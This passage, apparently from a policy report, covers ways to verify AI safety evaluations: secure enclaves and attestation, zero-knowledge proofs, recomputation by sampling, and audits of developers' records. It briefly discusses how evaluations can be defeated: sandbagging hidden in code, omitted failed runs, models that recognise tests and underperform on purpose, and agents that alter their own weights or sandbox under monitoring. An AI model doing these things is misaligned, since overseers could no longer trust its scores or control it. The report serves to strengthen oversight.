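Repeating the full exercise after every small update would be wasteful, so the evaluator can run short hacking tasks first and repeat the exercise only if the score rises noticeably. The evaluator should compare the score with that of the last version to undergo the full exercise, since small improvements could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering a repeat.

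The duty to report should fall mainly on the developer, which knows about most changes before anyone else. Commercial terms don't currently impose this duty. Facchini examined the public terms of five developers and one hosting company, and found that none guaranteed a stable model or promised to announce changes. Some developers publish notice periods of up to six months, but in both cases Facchini could check, the developer gave three months' notice instead of six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to its successor. Google disclosed the switch in an online list of changes, but the model's responses did not show it.

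An access agreement or a regulation therefore has to create the duty. Facchini proposes that every response be labeled with the model version that produced it, and that developers announce any change that calls for a new audit. The label is only the developer's statement, but an investigator could later check it against server records. The regulator should also regularly compare outputs obtained through ordinary accounts, in case a developer forgets to report a change or decides not to. If an unreported change is discovered, the developer should not be allowed to cite the old result until the evaluator has tested the new version.

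## Running tests inside secure enclaves

An evaluator that repeats a test after every update risks leaking its questions each time it sends them to the developer's computers. If each test had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the questions into training data, the chance that they were still secret after ten tests would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Contracts and promises to keep no logs reduce the risk, but the evaluator can't check that the developer has honoured them. Running the model on the evaluator's own machines would solve this, but developers hardly ever hand over their weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's weights in readable form so that it could keep its questions secret.

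Both sides can also load their secrets into a secure enclave, a computer that neither can look inside. The enclave outputs only the kind of result they agreed on in advance.

### How enclaves and attestation work

An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so a machine's owner who copied that memory would find only scrambled data. The chip running the enclave creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Early enclaves protected a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models.

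Encryption doesn't control what the software inside the enclave does with the data. That software could copy the evaluator's questions and send them to the developer. The evaluator therefore needs a hardware-signed attestation of exactly which software is running.

Each chip signs with a private key, which it derives from a secret number that the manufacturer put in it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the test program, hashes the next before passing control to it. The chip signs these hashes, and anyone can use the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator also sends a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so nobody can present an old one as new. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. If the evaluator encrypts its questions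 with that key, only that enclave can decrypt them.

A hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To learn which program, the evaluator needs the source code and a build process that always turns it into exactly the same file. The evaluator can then build the software and compare the hashes, or leave this to others, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

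### The procedure, step by step

Computer scientists explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, send in their balances and receive one name. In a model test, the secrets are weights and questions. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the exchange. A test on a set of hacking questions would go as follows:

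1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code and on who receives the result. Each can give the other a mock version of its secret files, so that both can write and try out their code without seeing the real ones.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and each checks the attestation for itself.
3. The developer encrypts and loads the weights, and the evaluator does the same with its questions.
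4. The enclave runs the test, but only after both sides have approved the code.
5. The enclave sends the agreed result, and nothing else, to the agreed recipients.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases whatever is left.

The enclave's host can switch it off but has no other special powers. A developer hosting the enclave could stop a run it expected to go badly, so the evaluator should report every run that ended early.

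In the millionaires example, both people can read the whole program. In a real test, the code that runs the model may reveal its architecture, and the grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. Hidden code can multiply tables of numbers, for example, but can't open a network connection. A tool called syft-restrict checks this when either side submits its code. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code can't send out the test questions, even without knowing what that code calculates.

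Checking that the hidden code uses only permitted arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it runs the model properly. A developer that wanted a low score could still hide sandbagging in the code, for example by spoiling the model's answers whenever a question mentions hacking. The evaluator can reduce this risk by making the developer commit to a hash of the code as well as the weights, so that an inspector can later check whether the public service uses the same code.

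### Three trials

Enclave tests have progressed from public stand-ins to real secrets in about two years.

| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits, 2025 | Double-blind tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Llama 3.1 8B, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is proprietary |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unused prompts from a private benchmark, and a second private set |
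| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Four processor cores on Amazon's cloud, no GPU | One NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud |
| Main finding | People took far longer than the computer | The method worked, at about 48 times the cost of a GPU | Two organisations used it with real secrets |

OpenMined ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2 instead of one of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of data instead of confidential questions. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

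The parties spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, and the total would probably have been much longer if real secrets had been at stake. The researcher who wrote the pilot's test could also see the model's architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide the design of an unreleased model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage system that also lets customers check the result. In the first stage, which is optional, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the compressed copy's hash to the original's. In the second, an enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. In the third, customers use the model inside another enclave, which won't start unless the model's hash matches the tested one. Each answer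 comes with a signed statement linking it to the test result.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge ran benchmarks on a heavily compressed Llama model inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic messages.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
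| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, so the cost rose by a factor of 2.2. Most of the gap with the GPU comes from running the model on ordinary processor cores. At the prototype's speed, a single attempt at the intrusion exercise that used the full budget of 100 million tokens would take more than 20 months and cost $5,800.

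GPUs with enclaves remove most of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use, but NVIDIA reported in 2023 that the overhead it measured on the H100 was below 5%. If NVIDIA is right, an attempt that takes 28 hours outside an enclave would take about 29 inside one.

### The Gemini tests

Evaluators first tested a company's proprietary model with a private benchmark inside an enclave in 2026. Two organisations did so separately, both testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside audits of leading developers effective and universal. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model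 had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

| | Could Google see it? | Could the evaluator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only in part |
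| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to its own prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

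The partners showed that such a test is possible and published their method, but they didn't publish Gemini's safety score or the cost of the test. They cite NVIDIA's figure for computing overhead and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The prompts mostly tested whether the model would give harmful answers, so a capability test would still need a helpful-only version of the model and much more elicitation.

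Everything known about the trial comes from organisations that took part in it. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, who work for Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute. The paper openly describes the weaknesses of the set-up, but no independent team has reported trying to break it.

### What an attestation proves

An attestation can prove that particular code ran on particular files and produced a particular result. The European Commission could use this to check whether a developer has obeyed an order to switch off logging. If the attested software contains no logging function, the Commission has evidence that nobody recorded its questions.

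An attestation can be valid even if the test is bad. If the evaluator measures hacking ability with a quiz on security terms, the enclave will still run the quiz correctly and attest to the result. Secrecy can also make mistakes harder to find, because a developer that never sees the questions can't point out a wrong answer in the marking scheme. The evaluator should have someone independent of both sides review the questions before the test.

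An attestation also doesn't show that the evaluator got the model to do its best. An evaluator could give the model one attempt and a small token budget, and the attestation would correctly record the resulting low score. An enclave also doesn't stop a model from recognising the test or deliberately underperforming. But enclaves could make better elicitation possible. If the developer approved the code, an evaluator could read the model's activations or fine-tune it without seeing the weights. The three trials only involved sending prompts and collecting answers, so this benefit is still hypothetical.

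The attestation identifies the file that the enclave loaded, but not the model that customers use. The third stage in the design by Schnabl and colleagues would link the two by also running the public service in enclaves. This would be a large change for a company with millions of users, and it was not part of the Gemini tests. Without it, the evaluator has to compare hashes or outputs after release.

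### Trusting the chip maker and the host

An enclave's protection normally fails only if the chip maker and the cloud company collude against the user, or if someone finds a flaw in the hardware or software. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers of software, because their source code is secret. But every customer gets the same version of those layers, and the cloud company can't alter them to spy on a particular evaluator, which makes the secrecy less worrying.

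In the Gemini tests, the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts hidden from Google. But Google owned the cloud that hosted the enclave, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore relied on Google for part of the evidence that Google could not read its prompts.

The set-up had two further gaps. First, Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components without a major engineering effort, so some of the code stayed hidden and outside the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.

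Google DeepMind says in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. There is good evidence that the method prevents accidental exposure, such as a prompt ending up in a log and later in a training set. The evidence that it would stop a deliberate effort by Google is weaker. An evaluator might accept that risk for prompts about hate speech. Isaac and colleagues also suggest using the method for sensitive cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments, but an intelligence agency would probably want the gaps closed before it loaded classified questions.

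Using another company's cloud would help. In the 2024 pilot, Anthropic supplied the model, Microsoft hosted the enclave, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services. But developers prefer to keep even encrypted weights on their own infrastructure.

Attacks on the hardware can also compromise enclaves. Researchers have inferred secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, disrupted enclaves with malicious signals, and misled processors about where data was stored. These attacks usually require some control over the machine, which the host has. Chip makers issue fixes, and because an attestation includes version numbers, an evaluator can refuse a machine with outdated firmware. A fix can't recover anything already stolen, though. A developer has more to lose from an undiscovered flaw than an evaluator does, because an evaluator can replace stolen questions but a developer can't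 make stolen weights secret again.

Running the same test on two brands of enclave makes the result harder to fake, because a cheat would have to break both, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because breaking either one would expose them. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

### What can leak out with the result

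Even a perfect enclave releases a test result, which can itself reveal secrets. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* distinguishes input privacy, which protects what goes into a computation, from output privacy, which concerns what people can learn from its output. Enclaves provide input privacy, but the two sides have to arrange output privacy themselves by limiting what the result contains.

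The size of the result limits how much of the model can leak. If the evaluator receives 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and each token carries about 2 bytes of information, the result totals about 1 megabyte. The compressed Llama model from the Cambridge trial, with 8 billion weights at half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. Even if the evaluator's code hid weights in every answer, a single test could leak only about 0.025% of the model.

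Test questions are far easier to smuggle out. If each of the 500 questions is 100 tokens long, the whole set takes up about 100 kilobytes, so 1 megabyte could hold ten copies. The developer should therefore receive much less data than the evaluator. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits, which is too little to reveal even one question. If its model does badly, the developer will want to know more, and the evaluator can describe the problem without quoting the questions, much as AVERI did in its confidential report.

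These limits apply to one test. An evaluator that runs hundreds of tests, or asks for token probabilities and activations as well as answers, gets much more information. The agreement should therefore cap the total information the evaluator gets across all tests.

### Agents and very large models

All three trials only asked a model to respond to prompts, but the intrusion exercise needs hours of traffic between the model and a simulated network. *Double Blind Evals* keeps questions secret with an approved list that bars hidden code from using any network.

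If a test needs a simulated network, the evaluator could put the whole network inside the enclave. Both sides would then have to review far more software, and any flaw in it could expose their secrets. The evaluator could instead keep the simulated network on its own machines and allow a single encrypted connection to the enclave. The developer would have to let the model's commands leave the enclave, but it already sends the model's output to every paying customer. A task that needs the open internet is a poor fit for an enclave, because each website the model visits could receive part of the evaluator's secrets.

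Encryption also makes dangerous agents harder to monitor. OpenAI and the UK institute both turned to closer monitoring after their incidents in July 2026, but a host cannot see inside an enclave, so the monitor would have to run there, with permission to stop the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because a model that altered its own weights or sandbox would change the hash and stop the test. That would require repeated checks during the run, because an ordinary attestation describes the software as it loads, and they also warn that someone with access could change the code afterwards.

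Models too large for one chip raise a different problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for the weights alone. The enclaves would then have to encrypt the traffic between chips, and even the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model, according to the 2024 pilot. The partners in the Gemini tests say their next step is clusters of many machines.

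Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and Google had made it generally available more than a year before the tests. Regulators worry most about the largest new models, which are the hardest to fit into an enclave. Compressing a model would save memory, but heavy compression could lower its test score and produce a false negative.

### What CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is meant to add

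Enclave tests will stay rare if lawyers and engineers have to negotiate each one from scratch. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study how to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will use PySyft and contribute to voluntary standards and best practices. It gives effects on workers and productivity as examples, but the same methods could be used to test for dangerous capabilities. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

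A standard would help most if it reduced the work people have to do. It could include a model contract, a list of functions that hidden code may call, and enclave software that independent experts have already reviewed. Participants in the 2024 pilot wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. A shared standard would also help evaluators compare competing products. Tinfoil (2026), for example, promotes a similar arrangement as a "verifiable clean room".

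The agreement does not require any developer to put a model in an enclave, but an Illinois law may create demand for enclaves. MINT Research notes that the law will require independent audits of the largest developers from January 2028. Auditors don't always need an enclave to check whether a company follows its own rules, but they might if the audit includes confidential tests.

For some tests, a trusted host is simpler than an enclave. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme, begun in July 2026, in which model providers and data owners submit material to NIST, which runs the tests in a closed environment. It starts with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Both sides have to trust NIST's staff and security, but they don't have to review each other's code. A developer that would trust a government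 laboratory with its weights gains little from an enclave, which is most valuable when the developer and evaluator can't agree on anyone to hold both sides' secrets.

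## Cryptographic proofs and recomputation

A developer and an evaluator who don't want to rely on a chip maker have two alternatives to a secure enclave. The developer can attach a mathematical proof to each answer, showing that a particular model produced it, or a machine that both sides trust can recompute some of the answers and compare the results with the originals.

### Proving something without revealing it

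A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Alice has two cups with 37 marbles in each. She wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without telling him what it is. She secretly prepares two bags of 63 marbles, and Bob chooses which bag to pour into which cup. Whichever he chooses, he then counts 100 marbles in each cup and learns nothing about the original number.

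If the cups held 37 and 40, Alice could prepare bags of 63 and 60, but half the time Bob would match them incorrectly and count 97 and 103. After ten rounds with fresh bags, her chance of escaping detection would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

Proofs about AI models combine a secret that the developer fixes in advance with checks that it can't predict. The verifier doesn't have to be present, because the developer can derive the checks from a hash of the values it has already fixed, which stops it from simply picking convenient ones. Anyone can examine the finished proof later.

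### How a developer proves a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic procedure. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that people can check without contacting whoever made it.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It rewrites the model's computation as a set of equations.
3. It runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof for each answer.
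4. It combines these proofs into evidence for the score.

The equations use only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, as Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. Take a tiny part of a model that has weights of 3 and −2 and receives the inputs 4 and 5. It multiplies to get 12 and −10, adds these to get 2, and passes the total on unless it is negative, in which case it passes on zero. The developer records every intermediate value, and an equation ties each one to the values before it. The final step is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the developer shows that the pair (2, 2) appears in a fixed table of permitted inputs and outputs. If it claimed a result of 7, at least one of these conditions would fail. For the whole model, the developer proves that it knows secret weights w for which

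C(x, w) = y,

where C is the computation, x the question and y the answer.

A real model produces too many values to check one by one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion for a single text of 16,384 tokens. The developer therefore encodes the values as polynomials, and the checker tests at random points whether two polynomials that should be equal are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With a degree of a million and 10^19 points to choose from, a false equation passes one check with probability at most one in ten trillion. To keep the weights secret, the developer mixes random numbers into whatever it reveals.

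The equations themselves can have loopholes. Numbers in these systems wrap round like the hours on a clock, where 14 and 2 look the same, so an equation can hold even when it is false in ordinary arithmetic. Solberg had to limit the size of the values to prevent this.

For the last step, the developer can publish all the answers and proofs, and anyone with the answer key can work out the score. But a rival could then train a copy of the model on the answers. To avoid this, the developer can publish only the score, with one more proof that the other proofs are valid and the correct answers were counted properly. This takes more computation and gets complicated when marking an answer involves running a program.

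### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

The first systems could handle only very small models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 weights, and proving one inference, which produces a single token, took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, proving a thousand one-token answers would take 32 days. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) also proved how a model was made. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can then prove other facts about the data or weights, such as whether the data include a copyrighted work. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. A regulator could in principle use the same method to check whether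 test questions had leaked into the training data.

| System | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

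In April 2026, Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights computationally prohibitive. Seven months later, Anthropic released FlashProve, a proof system it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare and tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Only about 17 billion of this model's weights take part in processing any one token, so the proof takes much less computation than the model's total size suggests. Even so, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

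Proofs of training are further behind. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes much longer than answering a question, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, while *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models of up to 13 billion weights.

### What it costs to prove a 1,000-question test

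Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens a second on one H100. If an H100 costs $3 an hour (an assumed price), a test of 1,000 questions works out as follows:

| | Sable, 4,096 tokens per question | FlashProve, 1,024 tokens per question |
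|---|---|---|
| Proving time on one GPU | 26 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Cost of the proofs | $64 | About $8 |
| Cost of processing the same text in an enclave | About $1.50 | About 10 cents |
| Total size of the proofs | 141 gigabytes | 19 gigabytes |
| Time to check them on one processor core | 5 hours | 6 hours |

The enclave figures are based on NVIDIA's 5% overhead and assume that the text already exists. Generating answers one token at a time is slower, so a real enclave run would cost more, but a developer using proofs also has to generate the answers.

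The proofs cost roughly 40 to 90 times as much as the enclave run, but $64 is still far less than the wages of the people who prepare a test. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to reject proofs for a set of short questions. But for the intrusion exercise, proving one attempt of 100 million tokens would cost about $1,600 at Sable's rate, and proving 59 attempts would cost about $92,000. The actual cost would be higher, because the work per token grows with the length of the text the model processes. FlashProve can't handle the exercise at all, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

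### What the proof leaves open

The developer produces the proof, so it has to see the test questions. An evaluator can keep the developer from training on them before the test by revealing them only after the developer has committed to its weights, and can write new questions for the next test. The developer still sees the questions, so classified ones need an enclave or a trusted host.

Some proofs can also reveal the weights. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them together would reveal the weights, so 19 tests of 1,000 questions each would be enough. Sable therefore suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and according to Infobae, Anthropic has warned that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

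Like an attestation, a proof doesn't show which model customers are using. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". To narrow it, South and colleagues suggest letting customers or auditors challenge a past answer. The developer would then have to prove that the committed weights could have produced that answer. Random challenges would make substituting another model risky, and the developer wouldn't have to prove every answer in advance.

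People also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to verify FlashProve's security properties. But Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the system's paper, Lean protocol and working code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

### Rerunning a random sample

Recomputation takes much less computation than cryptographic proof. The developer logs each prompt and answer with the settings and random seed used, and commits to a hash of the log. The evaluator chooses some records at random only after this commitment. A trusted machine then reruns them on the committed weights and reports any that don't match. This machine needs the weights, so it could be an enclave, or a computer on the developer's premises that both sides have inspected and that can send out only the result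 of the check.

If a share f of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is about the same whether the log has ten thousand records or a million.

Sampling works well when a developer has to falsify many records to change the result. To lower a score on 1,000 questions from 30% to 20%, a developer would have to falsify 100 answers, and rechecking 29 answers at random would expose this 95% of the time. In the intrusion exercise, however, a single hidden success among the 59 attempts could change the conclusion. Rechecking 29 attempts would find it only about half the time, so the evaluator should recheck them all. The trusted machine can do this without repeating the break-ins, by feeding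 the model the network's recorded replies and checking whether the model would have written the recorded commands.

Checking a sample of records cannot reveal one that the developer left out. A developer that ran the exercise 80 times and logged only 59 of the runs, all failures, would pass every such check. The evaluator can look for missing runs by comparing the log with the computing time used, since the 59 logged runs would account for only about three-quarters of it.

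### Why identical runs can differ

An honest rerun may still produce different text. Computers round the results of calculations with decimals, so the order of the calculations matters. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A GPU may change the order depending on its software or on how many other requests it is handling. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses, and every later token may then change.

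Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result in any order. But the converted model differs slightly from the original. Solberg found that the whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model preferred the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. Its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 83.2% to 81.8%, a small loss for a capability test. Matching a whole reply is much harder. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version of the model at every token. This is unsurprising, since if the two versions disagreed independently on 7% of tokens, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than 0.1% of the time.

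Evaluators who rerun the original model can allow for small differences instead. The trusted machine starts each comparison from the recorded text, so one changed token doesn't affect later comparisons. It accepts a token that was nearly tied with its own choice. A method called TOPLOC compares compact summaries of the model's activations, which vary only slightly between honest runs. Activation-DiFR works similarly and, according to MATS, a research training programme, needs only two output tokens to tell a heavily compressed model from the genuine one almost perfectly. Any tolerance lets a dishonest developer choose between near-ties to suit itself, but hiding a major ability this way would be difficult.

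Song (2026) tries to combine sampling with proof in *FlashProve-Next*. The developer runs its model normally and then proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct to within rounding error. The default setting needs 315 samples, far more than would be needed to catch large-scale cheating if the developer had only one try, because a developer that derives the samples from a hash can keep trying until it gets a lucky set. Song allows for 2^64 tries. The guarantee applies only if the developer falsifies at least half of the computation in one of the categories checked. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. In a less demanding setting with 153 samples, a proof for a model with only 600 million weights took 450 seconds, so the method is far from ready for the largest models.

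### Verification between states

Two rival governments might agree to limit dangerous AI, but neither would trust the other's chips, cloud companies or evaluators. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector has to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the owner can't let the inspector see its design.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of the marble trick. The inspector fires neutrons through an object presented as a warhead, and detectors behind it count how many get through. An ordinary image would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads the detectors with its negative. For a genuine warhead, the preloaded and new counts add up to the same total everywhere, apart from random noise, so the inspector sees a blank image, but a fake leaves a pattern. The owner can't prepare special detectors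 for a fake, because the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the object and which behind a reference warhead. Glaser, Goldston and others later demonstrated the principle on arrangements of metal cubes.

The method shows that two objects match, and requires a reference that the inspector believes is genuine. Hashes can do the same for two copies of a model. But no reference object exists for "cannot break into a network", so the analogy is much more useful for confirming a model's identity than for measuring its ability.

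Proposals for AI agreements therefore concentrate on chips and what they compute. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Also in 2025, Ben Harack and colleagues started from the agreements and asked how each could be verified, since governments may not sign what they can't check. In a working draft from MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya looks for a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres without exposing confidential work.

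These ideas could work together. Each state would declare its large data centres and log what the chips do. Monitoring devices would record hashes of the data passing between chips, so that nobody could rewrite the log afterwards. A jointly controlled computer would rerun a random sample of the declared work.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second (an invented figure). In 30 days they could perform about 10^25 calculations, enough to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time, secretly doing the same amount of work in the remaining 5% would take about 20 months. Inspectors can therefore calculate the maximum amount of secret work, even though they can't rule out cheating.

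| Part of the system | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Fixing weights and logs with hashes | Could be built now |
| Rerunning sampled answers | Could be built now, if both states accept the same machine |
| Proofs for short answers | Working prototypes |
| Proofs for long agent tasks or whole training runs | Needs research |
| Chips and monitors that a hostile owner can't fool | Needs research and attempts to break them |
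| Finding undeclared data centres | Satellite images and power use can reveal large ones, but small ones are harder to find |

Capability is harder to verify than computation because it leaves no comparable physical trace. Large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, but inspectors can measure an ability only by testing the model, and a rival state has strong reasons to hide what it can do. A state might refuse to let a rival test its best model for hacking ability, because the test would show the rival what to expect in a conflict. Improvements after the test might not involve large, visible use of computing power.

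States could more easily verify that an agreed test took place before release. They could record hashes of the model and the questions, run the test on a jointly controlled machine, and later check that the released weights match the recorded hash. They would still have to agree that the test was good enough, and neither could rule out that the other had a stronger model elsewhere. An engineer who has worked on a hidden model can report it even if no sensor has detected it, which is one reason half of the approaches Baker and colleagues describe depend on people.

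## Examining the developer's internal records and staff

Evaluators can learn things from a developer's files and employees that no test of a single model can show, such as whether the company has a stronger unreleased model, how fast its models are improving, and what its staff have done with them. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was a large jump over earlier models, but testing it could not show whether AI had done the research behind it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were research secrets.

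### What to ask for and how to check it

To check the claim that a model cannot complete the intrusion exercise, an evaluator could start with these records:

| Question | Records to request | How to cross-check them |
|---|---|---|
| Have the developer's staff got further than the evaluator? | Every internal run of similar exercises, including abandoned ones | Compare them with computing bills and rerun a few |
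| Does the company have a stronger model? | A list of large training runs, with dates and test scores | Compare it with chip use, and ask staff which model they use for their hardest work |
| Are abilities growing faster than before? | Scores of released and unreleased models on the same tests | Recalculate the trend with other start dates and other developers' models |
| Did anyone train the model to fail? | Training data, grading rules and the history of changes to both | Interview the people who made the changes, separately |
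| What do staff use the model for? | Agents' activity logs, permissions and spending | Compare them with staff surveys and watch people work |

The evaluator should ask for the original records as well as summaries, because whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out, and it should expect to ask more than once. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they asked OpenAI how it had put together the data they were analysing and requested a more complete set of transcripts because the first had gaps (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

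Interviews with staff help explain the records. A model's score on hacking tests might fall suddenly because the model got worse, a test computer broke, or someone changed the training, and an engineer who was there may know which. The evaluator should choose whom to interview, since a developer could otherwise offer only people who know little about the problem.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

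METR used these methods at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's list of what it received, reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, covers most of the company's research:

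| Subject | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|
| Test results | Scores of internal models, with sample tasks |
| Training | Computing power used, and gains in efficiency over time |
| Staff | Headcount, which employees had contributed to which advances, and surveys by team |
| Use of AI | Spending on AI agents, amounts of code written, and documents on research that AI did on its own |
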